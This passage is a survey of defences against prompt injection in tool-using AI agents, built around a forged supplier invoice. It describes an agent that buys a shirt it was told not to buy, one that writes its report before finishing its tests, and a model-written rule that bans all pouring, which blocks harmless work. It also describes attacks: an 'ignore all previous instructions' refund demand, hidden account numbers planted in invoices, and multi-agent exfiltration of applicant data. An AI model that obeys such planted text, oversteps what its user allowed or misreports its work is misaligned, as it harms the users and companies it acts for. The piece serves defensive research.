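Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, provide an open-source demonstration in which small mistakes in rules are easy to see. Developers can run it on their own computers, but it is not a refund service in use. The agent handles refunds for a shop. A customer with a 149-dollar order tells it to ignore its instructions, refund 10,000 dollars and print the server's environment variables, which can include secret keys. Saboo and Dong, who work at Google, argue that adding "never refund more than the order total" to the agent's instructions would not be a real barrier, because an attacker's text can override it and a new version of the model may treat it differently. Instead, they put fixed rules in front of the model and the database.

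One rule in the published code searches the customer's message for suspicious phrases, including "ignore previous instructions" and "10,000.00". The attack message in the same post contains "Ignore all previous instructions" and "$10,000", so it matches none of the phrases. Another rule checks the proposed action instead, and it stops the refund by blocking any update to the orders table that doesn't contain the text "149.00".

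This rule also has a flaw. It allows a refund of 9149.00 dollars, because that amount contains the characters "149.00", but blocks a legitimate refund of 89 dollars on another order. A working version would read the amount as a number and compare it with the order's total in the database. Saboo and Dong sensibly recommend testing rules automatically, like any other software, but their four sample tests cover neither case.

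### Where the false alarms come from

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) evaluated a rule-based check on shell commands, the typed instructions that agents often use to run programs. The check tested whether a command's syntax was correct, whether the program existed and whether the program accepted the command's options, or flags. The test set had 9,930 commands for 482 programs, of which 1,986 commands were valid and the rest contained deliberate errors.

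It caught 95.8 percent of the invalid commands. Its false alarm rate, the share of legitimate actions it stopped, was 10.0 percent, or 198 of the 1,986 valid commands. The flag check raised all 198 false alarms. The syntax and program checks together caught half of the invalid commands without raising any.

The flag check made mistakes because the software Althoubi used to extract each program's flags from its help text and manual missed some. Letting through the most ambiguous type of flag lowered the false alarm rate to 7.0 percent. The check still caught just as many errors, but it was certain to, because none of the deliberately introduced errors used that type of flag. The errors were also artificial, and the study assumed that nobody was trying to deceive the check.

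The accounts-payable rules have the same weakness. Checking that an amount is a number is very unlikely to go wrong, but checking that an account is legitimate depends on an accurate supplier table. If Northgate really has moved its account, the table is out of date and the check raises a false alarm.

The main objection to written rules is that they cover only what their writers foresaw and become outdated as suppliers, prices and software change. In the *ActGov* experiments, the system was tested on the tasks in AgentDyn with rules developed on AgentDojo, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 60 to 10 percent. No attacks succeeded, but mainly because the rules stopped almost everything.

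Rules are still a strong choice where the facts are easy to look up. The same call in the same state always gets the same answer, and an auditor can read the line that stopped a payment. Althoubi's check took about 2.5 milliseconds per command and needed no language model. Most importantly, persuasive text can't change a rule's result, a guarantee that a second model judging the payment doesn't offer. An invoice might convince the agent that Northgate has a new account and that payment is urgent, but the comparison with the supplier table still gives the same result.

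### Can a model write the rules?

One reply to the objection is that language models can draft rules quickly and update them when circumstances change. Wang and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's o1. For the coding and robot agents, they gave it about a tenth of the risky cases as examples. Its rules caught 87 percent of the remaining risky code. For the driving agent, o1 was given no examples, and its rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios, while rules written by people prevented them in all eight. The robot results are harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues report 95.56 percent both as the share of risky cases stopped and as precision, the share of stopped cases that were actually risky. They also report that the rules caught only 70.96 percent of risky cases, so the higher figure is probably precision.

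Some rules were too narrow and protected only the files named in the examples, but not similar ones. Others were too broad. For example, when asked to prevent dangerous pouring, the model banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. A person reading that rule would notice the problem at once, which is a good reason to have people review the drafts.

The *ActGov* results support the same conclusion. Under rules developed with human review and ten rounds of revision by GPT-5.5, agents completed 60 percent of AgentDyn tasks. Under fully automatic versions, developed with five rounds and less training data, they completed between 28 and 53 percent, depending on which model wrote the rules. Human review may explain only part of the gap, because the set-ups also differed in other ways. Attack success stayed below 1 percent in every version, so the weaker rules mostly reduced the number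 of tasks completed.

Before deployment, ActGov uses a solver to check the drafted rules for any combination of field values that they would allow but that would break a stated security requirement. If the solver finds one, the model revises the rules. This can prove that the rules meet the stated requirements, but people still have to think of those requirements. If nobody has written that a changed bank account needs confirmation, the solver won't report that the requirement is missing.

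Updating rules while the agent works is riskier, because the model updating them then reads the same untrusted material as the agent. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for this. Progent first asks a model whether the policy needs updating, without showing it the tool's output, and then asks for the new policy with the output included. The paper argues that the defence still depends on the model filtering out malicious instructions at the second step.

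Progent's solver addresses part of this criticism because it detects any update that would allow new calls, called an expansion, but it can't determine whether the expansion is legitimate. Only 6 percent of updates in the AgentDojo experiments were expansions, so asking a person about each one may be practical. Attack success fell to zero when people reviewed the initial policies and every expansion. Suppose an email announces Northgate's new bank details and the model proposes adding the account ending 7731 to the policy. The solver would classify this as an expansion whether the email came from Northgate or from a thief, so someone would still have to call Northgate to check.

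## Expected actions derived from the user's request

A system can work out a plan of expected actions from the user's request before the agent opens an email or an invoice, whereas Progent updates its rules while the agent works. An attacker who controls the invoice can't influence a plan that already exists. The plan can also be narrower than standing rules. For example, a plan made from "pay the March invoice from Northgate" covers only one supplier and one bill.

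The approach assumes that the request itself is trustworthy. If the clerk pastes a supplier's email into her request, the planner reads the supplier's text along with hers.

### From a request to a plan

The planner is usually a language model that is given only the request and the tool descriptions. Suppose read_invoice can find an invoice by supplier and month. For the Northgate request, the planner first lists the tools in order: read the invoice, look up the purchase order, send the payment. It then writes a checklist of arguments for each call. The clerk named the supplier and the month, so the planner can fill those in at once. The amount isn't available yet, so the planner leaves that value open and records which step should supply it.

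```
1. read_invoice
     supplier = "Northgate Packaging"    from the request
     month    = "March"                  from the request

2. look_up_order
     invoice  = open: number found in step 1

3. send_payment
     payee    = "Northgate Packaging"    from the request
     currency = "USD"                    from the tool's schema
     invoice  = open: number found in step 1
     amount   = open: total found in step 1
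     account  = open: account found in step 1
```

The check stores this plan where the agent can't change it and compares each later call with the plan. Suppose the invoice is for $48,000, gives the account ending in 7731 and contains hidden instructions. The agent might then propose the following calls.

| Proposed call | Comparison with the plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read Northgate's March invoice | Matches step 1 | Allowed |
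| Email the supplier list to an outside address | No step sends an email | Stopped |
| Look up the order for this invoice | Matches step 2 | Allowed |
| Pay 48,000 to a different company | The request fixes the payee | Stopped |
| Pay 48,000 to Northgate, account ending 7731 | Every argument matches step 3 | Allowed |
| Make the same payment again | Step 3 is already complete | Stopped |

A list of tools alone would have allowed the payment to a different company, because send_payment is on the list. *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a user who asks for a flight from Paris to London and an injected instruction to book one from London to New York. Both bookings use the same tool, so only the argument checklist can distinguish them.

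The plan still allows the payment to the account ending 7731, which may belong to a thief.

### Where the account number came from

The clerk didn't give an account number, so the planner left it to be filled in from the invoice. The agent can follow this plan exactly and still pay a thief, because whoever wrote the invoice chose the account. The amount comes from the invoice too, but a forger gains little by inflating it if the check also compares it with the purchase order.

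The company can close this gap with a provenance condition that accepts only accounts from the supplier table. The planner then has to add a step that looks up Northgate's record, which returns the account ending 2210. If the agent instead proposes the account ending 7731, the check traces it to the invoice and stops the payment.

The provenance record has to follow a value through every step that copies or changes it. If a model summarises the invoice and the agent takes the account from the summary, the account still came from the invoice. A check that recorded only the most recent step would treat the account as the company's own data.

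CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps this record by turning the request into a computer program. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it divides the work between two language models. One model sees the request and the tool descriptions and writes the program. The other reads untrusted material but has no access to tools that act. A simplified program for the Northgate request would look like this:

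```
invoice = read_invoice("Northgate Packaging", "March")
order   = look_up_order(invoice.number)
account = reading_model("Find the account number", invoice.text)
send_payment("Northgate Packaging", account,
             invoice.total, "USD", invoice.number)
```

An interpreter runs the program and tracks which earlier values each new value depends on. Before each tool call, it checks the arguments and their provenance against the operator's security policies. Hidden text in the invoice might make the reading model return the wrong account, but it can't add a line that sends an email, because the program already exists. The text can still influence which branch of the program runs. If the program pays urgent invoices today and others on Friday, a forger can mark the invoice urgent to have it paid today.

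The fixed program therefore protects the choice of tools, and the policies protect the open values. Without a policy on accounts, the program above would pay the account ending 7731. Peters-Gill and colleagues turned the policies off in their experiments, so their results measure only the fixed program's protection.

In the DRIFT experiments, Li and colleagues also tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. CaMeL reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 30.7 percent without a defence to zero. It also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 48.3 to 35.4 percent, and the agent used about seven times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

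Newer models also complete fewer tasks when they use CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on AssetOpsBench, in which a central agent hands parts of professional tasks to specialised agents. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so the researchers had to add a description of each tool's output format to get reasonable results.

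They also found that the provenance record can be lost when one agent passes work to another. In their demonstration, a central agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarised it, and asked a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. An instruction planted in the database asked for a copy to go to an outside email address. The first two agents kept to their programs, but the central agent put the summary into its instruction to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' data to the attacker, even though all three agents were running CaMeL.

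Their solution is to send instructions and data through separate channels. The receiving agent's planning model sees only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9 percent without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the separate channels. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without a defence, so these attacks provide little evidence of how well the newest models would withstand stronger ones. The demonstration is still a useful warning for a company that has one agent read invoices and another pay them. If the first writes "pay this bill" and pastes in the invoice, the second may treat a forger's text as a request from its user.

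### Judging a departure from the plan

An honest agent will sometimes need a step that the planner left out, such as looking up Northgate's payment terms. DRIFT starts with a list of tools and a checklist much like the Northgate plan, but a second component, the validator, can approve departures from them.

The validator is a language model that first sorts the unplanned tool into one of three classes. "Read" tools only retrieve information, "write" tools change data, and "execute" tools interact with an outside party, for example by sending an email. The validator automatically approves unplanned reads. For the other two classes, it decides whether the call fits the user's request and adds it to the plan if it does. Otherwise, the agent has to ask the user. Before the agent stores a tool's output, a third component removes any instructions in it that conflict with the user's request.

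This would let the accounts-payable agent look up payment terms without delay but require approval for an unplanned second payment. Automatic approval of reads relies on the model classifying tools correctly. Loading a web page looks like reading, but the address the agent requests can carry confidential data to the site's owner. The validator also wouldn't stop a payment to the account ending 7731 if the checklist specifies the account given on the invoice, because the payment would then match the plan.

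Li and colleagues added the components one at a time to an agent using GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo.

| Components in use | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Plan | 43.2% | 36.2% | 2.1% |
| Plan and validator | 58.5% | 45.8% | 5.4% |
| Plan, validator and removal of instructions | 57.3% | 50.9% | 1.4% |

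The plan alone stopped most attacks, but in tests without attacks it cut the number of tasks the agent completed by about a third. With a fixed plan, the task success rate fell sharply once a task needed three or more steps. The validator recovered most of the lost tasks but let a few more attacks through. The researchers also wrote attacks to get past the component that removes instructions, but these raised the attack success rate against the full system to only about 2 percent.

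DRIFT decides whether to allow a call, but if it refuses a payment, the supplier doesn't get paid. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the proposed action with an alternative. In its example, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, and the invoice contains a line redirecting the money to account C. The agent may take the amount from the invoice but must take the recipient from the user. The agent proposes paying C, and the system should choose the alternative, which is to pay B. When no other action is available, the alternative is to refuse.

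PROVISO separates trusted observations, which come from the user and the operator, from external ones, which include everything the agent reads while working. Existing language software converts each piece of text into numbers, and PROVISO adds a label for its source. A fairly small neural network, with 17.4 million trainable parameters, then estimates how good the outcome of each action would be. The network learns from examples with known outcomes instead of being given the rule about recipients, so it can make mistakes that a comparison with the supplier table can't.

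On AgentDojo, with Google's Gemma 4 31B as the agent, PROVISO completed 87.6 percent of tasks without an attack and 85.4 percent under attack, and 0.28 percent of attacks succeeded. DRIFT's figures were 84.5, 81.0 and 0.32 percent, so PROVISO completed somewhat more tasks with about the same security. This is weak evidence that tracking provenance helps, because in this test PROVISO received external material as part of the two candidate runs, without a separate label.

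A smaller experiment by Yan and colleagues tests provenance more directly. In its payment task, the user authorises an invoice, and the ledger and payment notes contradict that authorisation in a quarter of the cases. PROVISO scored 88.5 percent on utility, with unsafe transfers below 0.4 percent. Its network normally consults the sources twice. When the researchers suppressed the second consultation, utility fell to 78.5 percent, and the drop was 13 points larger in cases where the sources disagreed. This suggests that the network uses the second consultation to resolve conflicts.

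The researchers trained the network separately for each benchmark, using labelled outcomes, and didn't test it against attacks designed to fool it. To compare two courses of action, PROVISO has to run both in a copy of the environment, so a company would need a realistic simulation of its payment system. The division into trusted and external sources is also too coarse for the Northgate payment, because anything a tool returns counts as external. The supplier table is therefore treated the same way as a forged invoice unless the operator includes the table in its policy.

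### Work that nobody can plan in advance

The main objection to planning first is that the actions many tasks require become clear only once the agent has started. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that earlier tests hid this problem. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to plan as it goes. By contrast, when a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a named file, it's clear from the start that the agent must read the file and send the money.

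AgentDyn's 60 tasks are less predictable. An agent might find an instruction on a checkout page to log in first, and the site might then email it a one-time code. A planner that has seen only the shopping request would have to anticipate both steps. The table gives the share of tasks that agents completed when there was no attack.

| Model | No defence | CaMeL | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 0% | 30.0% |
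| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 0% | 36.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 0% | 11.7% |

No attack succeeded against CaMeL either, but this doesn't show that CaMeL can complete tasks, since an agent that took no actions would get the same result. Li and colleagues attribute CaMeL's result to its fixed program, which can't adapt to what the agent finds.

That is probably not the whole explanation. A program can contain branches and loops, so a planner can prepare for some surprises. *AutoDojo* (2026), a later benchmark study, classes 12 of the same 60 tasks as open in their actions, 30 as open in their parameters and 18 as fully specified by the request. One would expect a planner to complete at least a few of those 18. The *AutoDojo* researchers chose not to run CaMeL on AgentDyn because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each group of tasks, and Peters-Gill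 and colleagues found that it also needs detailed descriptions of the tools' outputs. Some of the failures may therefore come from the set-up. Three of the AgentDyn researchers also developed DRIFT, which does better in the comparison.

The objection still stands even if the zero is too harsh. DRIFT can revise its plan, yet it still lost about 30 to 45 percent of the tasks that the three stronger models completed without a defence. The accounts-payable agent could easily meet the same difficulty. For example, Northgate's invoice might mention a credit note and ask the customer to deduct it from the total. The plan has no step for finding a credit note, and the request to deduct it is an instruction from an outsider, which the plan is meant to prevent from changing the agent's actions.

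### Replanning and asking the user

When a plan fails, the system can make a new one, but doing so can expose it to injection. Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kaer* that a system which regenerates its policy at every step from what the agents have found so far is as exposed to injection as an ordinary agent. A plan that covers every contingency in advance doesn't help much either, because it permits too much.

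Kaer is designed for systems in which a central program assigns parts of a task to several agents, any of which might be malicious. To limit the information the planner receives about a failure, Kaer makes the failed agent choose a reason from a fixed list and passes none of the agent's own text to the planner. The planner then repairs the plan with a fixed set of operations that can change only unfinished steps. The central program accepts the new plan only if it meets the same policies as the original.

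Mallick and colleagues tested Kaer on tasks they wrote to require replanning. Kaer blocked 92.3 percent of attacks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.0 percent with GPT-5.6 Terra. ControlValve, an earlier defence that limits replanning to the agents and paths allowed at the start, blocked 69.8 and 80.4 percent, and a system without a defence blocked 35.0 and 47.8 percent. When there was no attack, Kaer completed 64.3 and 65.7 percent of tasks, and ControlValve completed 54.3 and 34.3 percent.

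These results suggest that an agent can recover from many failures without giving outsiders control of the plan. If the accounts-payable agent found no purchase order, it could report that information was missing, and the planner could add a search of the archive. But a fixed list would probably have no entry for "the supplier wants a credit note deducted". The researchers acknowledge that their templates make some tasks harder to complete. Kaer also doesn't protect against an agent passing bad arguments to a tool it is allowed to use, such as making a payment to the account ending 7731.

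The other reply is to ask the user. This could resolve the credit note in a minute, because the clerk can look at it and change her request. The new request is trusted, so the planner can safely use it. The question has to say where any doubtful value came from. For example, the clerk might quickly approve "Pay Northgate 48,000 dollars?", but she would know what to check if the question were "Pay the account ending 7731, which appears only on the invoice?"

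None of the AgentDyn or DRIFT results above measure how much this would help. In the AgentDyn experiments, Li and colleagues instructed the agents not to request confirmation, because agents that stopped to ask left their tasks unfinished. In the DRIFT experiments, a question to the user counted as a refusal. A real user would presumably approve some of those calls, so DRIFT might complete more tasks in practice than in the tests, but it would interrupt people. A user who approved everything would also let more attacks through.

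### Signed limits on a payment

When an agent buys something from another company, the seller usually can't see what the user asked for. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026), a Fortune article, describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than 30 dollars but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The user had authorised the agent to use the shop weeks earlier, and the agent still holds a valid access token, a piece of data that a service accepts as proof of permission. The instruction not to buy never leaves the company that runs the agent, so the retailer sees only that the token permits a purchase and completes the order.

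Luitel proposes that the agent's provider convert each request into limits that other companies' software can check. For the shirt, these might allow 15 minutes of searching and no purchases. The user would approve the limits before the agent starts, and the provider would sign them digitally. The retailer, which can stop the sale, would compare the order with the limits at checkout.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) already does part of this. The version current in late August 2026, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses signed records called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Each can be open, setting conditions for a future purchase, or closed, authorising one particular purchase.

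AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes the example of a user who wants a pair of shoes once the price drops below 100 dollars. The process runs as follows:

1. The agent repeats back what it thinks the user wants. The user confirms this on a trusted screen, which must run without a language model, and signs the open mandates. These also name the agent's cryptographic key, so that nobody else can use them, and should expire as soon as the task allows.
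2. When the price falls to, say, 95 dollars, the merchant signs a record of the exact purchase. The agent signs closed mandates for it.
3. The merchant compares the purchase with the user's conditions, and the company that supplies the payment credential does the same for the payment. Ordinary software has to make both comparisons.

A digital fingerprint ties the payment to that one purchase. If the user is present, they can sign the closed mandates directly. In the shirt example, the user would not have signed a mandate to buy, so a retailer that required one would refuse the order. A retailer that accepted an ordinary access token would still sell the shirt.

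Card networks have started to impose related requirements. According to a legal alert on Mondaq, Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register with it, verify the user's instruction and enforce controls that reflect the scope of what the user delegated. Mastercard has also issued rules or guidance. The alert doesn't explain how closely Visa's controls have to follow each request. This matters for the shirt because a monthly spending limit could reflect what the user delegated in general and still allow a purchase that today's instruction forbids.

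Both approaches depend on the limits being right. AP2 does not specify how the agent turns a request into a mandate, so a user who doesn't notice that the agent misread the request can sign the wrong conditions. Correct conditions can also be incomplete. The lawyers writing on Mondaq give the example of a flight that meets all of a traveller's stated requirements but leaves one hour to clear customs, recheck bags and catch the connection. They recommend asking the user before higher-risk transactions, such as those with unusual merchants or amounts.

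AP2 focuses on purchases from merchants, and its documentation still lists real-time bank transfers as a planned addition. But if suppliers signed their invoices the way merchants sign in AP2, the check could verify that the account number ending 7731 came from Northgate, provided the company had not taken Northgate's key from the invoice itself.

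## Expected actions learned from past behaviour

When no rule or plan covers a payment, software can check it against the company's past payments. If the company has always paid Northgate at the account ending 2210, the software can learn this and flag a Northgate payment to the account ending 7731.

Security researchers have used this idea since the 1980s. In Dorothy Denning's intrusion-detection model of 1987, software keeps a profile of each user's past activity. It compares new log entries with the profile, reports those that don't fit, and updates the profile as habits change.

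*A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) profiles programs rather than people. Unix programs do things like open files and send data by making requests to the operating system, called system calls, which are much like an agent's tool calls. The researchers defined a program's normal behaviour by which system calls tend to occur close together. In initial experiments, this definition remained stable while standard programs ran normally, and the researchers could use it to detect several common intrusions involving the mail program sendmail and the printing program lpr.

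The same method works on the accounts-payable agent's tool calls. Suppose the software records every group of three consecutive calls in past runs:

```
Past run:     read, look up, pay, read, look up, pay

Groups seen:  (read, look up, pay)
              (look up, pay, read)
              (pay, read, look up)

New run:      read, look up, pay, read, pay
New group:    (pay, read, pay)
```

In the new run, the agent has skipped the purchase-order lookup for the second invoice. The check can stop the payment for that invoice even though nobody wrote a rule requiring the lookup. But this profile contains only the names of the calls, so if the agent does look up the order, a payment to the account ending 7731 fits the profile.

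Later researchers criticised system-call profiles for raising too many false alarms. They also showed that an attacker who knows the profile can use what they called a mimicry attack, which is arranged to follow normal sequences of system calls.

### Scoring a payment

To use more than the order of calls, designers usually compute an anomaly score, a number that says how far an action departs from a model of past normal behaviour. This takes five steps:

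1. Record runs that people believe were legitimate.
2. Choose features, such as the amount, the account or the preceding calls. The check can't notice anything that the features leave out.
3. Fit a model of normal to those features. This may be as simple as an average and a measure of spread.
4. Compute the score of each proposed action under the model.
5. Set a threshold above which the check stops the action.

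Suppose the company's office cleaner usually bills about 4,000 dollars, and the agent proposes a payment of 9,600. Ratios are a better guide than differences here, because a bill can double but can't fall below zero. The software therefore takes the natural logarithm of each amount, which makes 2,000 and 8,000 dollars equally far from 4,000. If the past amounts centre on 4,000 dollars with a standard deviation of 0.3 in log units, the score is:

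```
score = |ln(9,600) − ln(4,000)| / 0.3
      = 0.875 / 0.3
      = 2.9 standard deviations
```

With a threshold of 3, the check allows the payment, because it accepts any amount from about 1,630 to 9,840 dollars. With a threshold of 2.5, it stops any payment above about 8,470 dollars.

If the logarithms followed a bell curve, only about one legitimate payment in 280 would be this far out. But real bills may not follow one. If the cleaner does a deep clean every December, a 9,600-dollar bill might come every year.

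### A limit on false alarms

A conformal p-value avoids the assumption of a bell curve by comparing the new score directly with past scores:

```
p = (1 + number of past cases at least as extreme) / (n + 1)
```

Here n is the number of past cases. If the company has made 199 payments to the cleaner and three were at least as far from the centre as 9,600 dollars, p is 4/200, or 0.02. A low p means that few past payments were as unusual as this one.

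The p-value limits false alarms if the past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely. A legitimate new payment is then equally likely to have any rank among the 200, so the chance that it is one of the ten most extreme is at most 10 in 200. A company that stops every payment with a p-value of 0.05 or less will therefore stop at most 5 percent of legitimate payments on average, whatever the shape of the distribution.

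The check is less useful when the payment history is short. With 19 past payments, the p-value can't fall below 1/20, or 0.05, even for a bill of 4 million dollars. If the company sets its threshold at 0.01 to get a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the check can't stop any payment to the cleaner until there are at least 99 past payments, which takes more than eight years if the cleaner bills monthly.

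In practice, the software needs even more past payments, because it usually uses some to estimate the centre and spread and others for the count. If it used the same payments for both, they would look slightly more ordinary than the new one.

The company could pool the scores of all 50 suppliers to get a longer history, but the guarantee would then hold only across the whole pool. A supplier with irregular bills could have far more than 5 percent of its payments stopped, while another has almost none.

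The guarantee also doesn't cover the miss rate. A thief's fake cleaning bill for 4,100 dollars will get a p-value close to 1.

### Agent-Sentry

Agent-Sentry, the system by Sequeira and Iqbal, learns mainly from where the values in past calls came from. For every run, it builds a provenance graph, which links each argument to its source. For the Northgate payment, part of the graph would look like this:

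```
clerk's request  -- payee -->    send_payment
read_invoice     -- account -->  send_payment
read_invoice     -- amount -->   send_payment
```

The graph also records whether the agent copied each value, derived it from something else or generated it. The operator classifies the tools in advance as trusted or untrusted. For example, a tool that reads the company's own contact list is trusted, while one that reads incoming email is untrusted because outsiders write the emails.

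The first of three layers is a classifier that uses the graph to label each proposed action as allowed, blocked or ambiguous. Sequeira and Iqbal built two versions. One uses XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, to estimate the probability of an attack from 17 features. These include the share of arguments from untrusted sources and whether a value has passed through several untrusted sources in a row. They trained it on both attacks and legitimate runs, so it learns how the two differ, not just what is normal.

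The other version uses 11 hand-written tests. Eight check for departures from past runs, such as an unfamiliar pair of consecutive actions. The other three check for signs of legitimacy, such as every sensitive value appearing in the user's request. The software then searches labelled runs for combinations of test results that occurred only in attacks or only in legitimate actions. An action that matches no combination runs by default. This is an odd choice for a system meant to flag anything outside its learned bounds, because a new kind of attack may match no combination.

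Ambiguous actions are checked against the allowlist of argument values from past legitimate runs. The list covers 16 types of argument whose values tend to recur, such as recipients and account numbers. An action passes if its values for these arguments are on the list and come from trusted sources. The list leaves out amounts because they change too often, and neither version of the classifier measures the size of a payment. A payment with a misplaced decimal point could therefore get through both layers.

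A language model judges the remaining actions. It receives the user's request, the proposed call, the provenance and short excerpts from the untrusted sources. Its instructions are to allow a value from a document's ordinary content, such as the account field on a bill, and to block one from a passage containing commands for the agent.

One attack in the tests shows why the source of a value matters. The user asks the agent to delete a calendar event, but planted text tells it to email a contact named Lily. Users legitimately ask the agent to email Lily in other tasks, so a list of addresses would have to allow both the legitimate emails and the planted one, or block them all. Agent-Sentry traces the address to an untrusted source and passes the call to the judge, which blocks it because the user didn't ask for an email.

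The Northgate payment is harder. If the invoice contains an instruction in white text to use the account ending 7731, the judge should block the payment. If a forger prints that account in the box for bank details, the judge will probably allow it. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that a realistic fake invoice can get past their system. The allowlist doesn't contain the account, so the software has enough evidence to block the payment, but the judge makes the final decision.

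Agent-Sentry also relies on the agent to report where each value came from. Sequeira and Iqbal assume that the underlying model is trustworthy at first but that an attacker can take control of it during a run, after which it might report false sources. To reduce this risk, Agent-Sentry searches the text of earlier tool results for the reported values, but the researchers concede that it still depends on the agent's reports.

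### The results on new runs

Sequeira and Iqbal report in their abstract that Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3 percent of the injection attacks that had worked on the unprotected agent and allowed 95.1 percent of legitimate runs. The table comparing it with other systems gives the same figures, but the introduction and an appendix table give 95.4 percent for legitimate runs.

The small discrepancy matters less than the test method. Agent-Sentry's rule-based version was fitted on all 670 runs from AgentDojo and AgentDyn and then tested on the same runs. The paper's justification is that the policies of Progent and CaMeL, the systems in the comparison, also draw on the full benchmark. But testing on the same runs doesn't show how well Agent-Sentry handles runs it hasn't seen.

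For a larger test, the researchers had a language model write 757 tasks and 3,734 rewordings of them. They kept 5,380 runs, including 2,081 successful attacks. The table gives the results on runs they did not use to fit the system.

| Runs used for fitting | Runs used for testing | Classifier | Legitimate runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tasks | Other generated tasks | XGBoost | 96.4% | 96.8% |
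| Generated tasks | Other generated tasks | Rules | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| Generated tasks | Benchmarks | XGBoost | 64.4% | 90.9% |
| Generated tasks | Benchmarks | Rules | 79.1% | 95.0% |
| Benchmarks, plus some generated tasks | Other benchmark runs | XGBoost | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| Benchmarks | Other benchmark runs | Rules | 87.1% | 93.2% |

The system blocked at least 90 percent of attacks in every test, but its false alarm rate ranged from 3.6 to 35.6 percent, partly because of how the requests were worded. Most of the generated requests include at least one sensitive value, such as the recipient's account number. The benchmark requests often have the agent read a file and pay whatever bill it finds there, which makes a legitimate payment look much more like an attack.

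Sequeira and Iqbal argue that the generated requests are more realistic. This may be true for many agents, but a clerk uses an accounts-payable agent to avoid typing account numbers, so the benchmark results are probably a better guide for that company.

Progent allowed 93.7 percent of legitimate benchmark runs and blocked 88.4 percent of attacks. On unseen runs, Agent-Sentry's rule-based version blocked more attacks than Progent but also stopped about twice as many legitimate runs.

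It is unclear how much the learned profile adds to the judge. On the generated tasks, the judge alone allowed 98.0 percent of legitimate runs and blocked 95.4 percent of attacks, about as good as the full system. The clearest gain is speed, because the XGBoost version sent only 3.1 percent of decisions to the judge, reducing the average delay per run from 2.4 seconds to 0.07. That version also relied less on the judge's prompt, which matters because with a simpler prompt the judge allowed only 82.0 percent of legitimate runs and blocked only 75.5 percent of attacks. The allowlist settled just 0.8 percent of decisions.

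The provenance graph seems to make the system less sensitive to an attack's wording. The system blocked between 90.8 and 92.3 percent of attacks with each of three styles of planted instruction.

### Learning from whole runs

Other systems look for anomalies in an agent's complete sequence of steps. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns the usual workflow of one particular agent. It first arranges the agent's tools in levels by their order in past runs. It then splits each run into short paths through the levels, and a language model summarises the conditions under which the agent took each path. In a clinic, one summary might be that the agent sends patients with knee or arm pain to orthopaedics. *TraceAegis* treats a new run as abnormal if it takes an unfamiliar path, or a familiar one under the wrong conditions.

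*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trains a small neural network on good runs from many kinds of agents. The network compresses a run into 128 numbers and tries to reconstruct the steps from them. If the reconstruction is poor, the sequence is unusual. The network also learns to match each task with its own run and not with others, so it can detect a sensible plan for the wrong task.

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took correct runs and added errors such as wrong arguments, pointless loops or a failure to stop when the task was complete. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to recognise a faulty run and find its first bad step. The model therefore learns about errors in general rather than one agent's habits.

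The table uses the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged runs that are abnormal with the share of abnormal runs that the system flags. A perfect score is 1.

| System | Data | Results |
|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis | 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each of two agents | Best F1 of 0.965 for a clinic agent and 0.936 for a procurement agent |
| Trajectory Guard | 5,752 good runs for training | F1 of 0.88 and 0.94 on two sets with artificial errors |
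| TrajAD | 63,484 runs, half of them faulty | F1 of 0.82, with the first bad step correctly identified in 53.8% of cases |

These scores aren't directly comparable because the tests contain different errors. The procurement agent is the closest to accounts payable, and the best result for it implies about 18 false alarms in 300 normal runs and 20 misses in 300 abnormal ones. TraceAegis caught all 150 runs that broke the usual workflow. The 20 misses were all among the 150 runs that made calls in a familiar order but with the wrong content, such as a request for a service sent to the equipment division.

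A changed account number is an error of this kind. TraceAegis is also weak here because it needs only one item to match when it compares the conditions for a step. If the payee is still Northgate, the payment might pass despite the new account.

Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on a technology company's agent that searches software for vulnerabilities. It detected 132 of 140 deliberately altered workflows, including one in which the agent wrote its report before finishing the tests. They don't report a false alarm rate for this trial. TraceAegis examines logs of calls that have already run, so a company would have to adapt it to stop a payment before it goes through.

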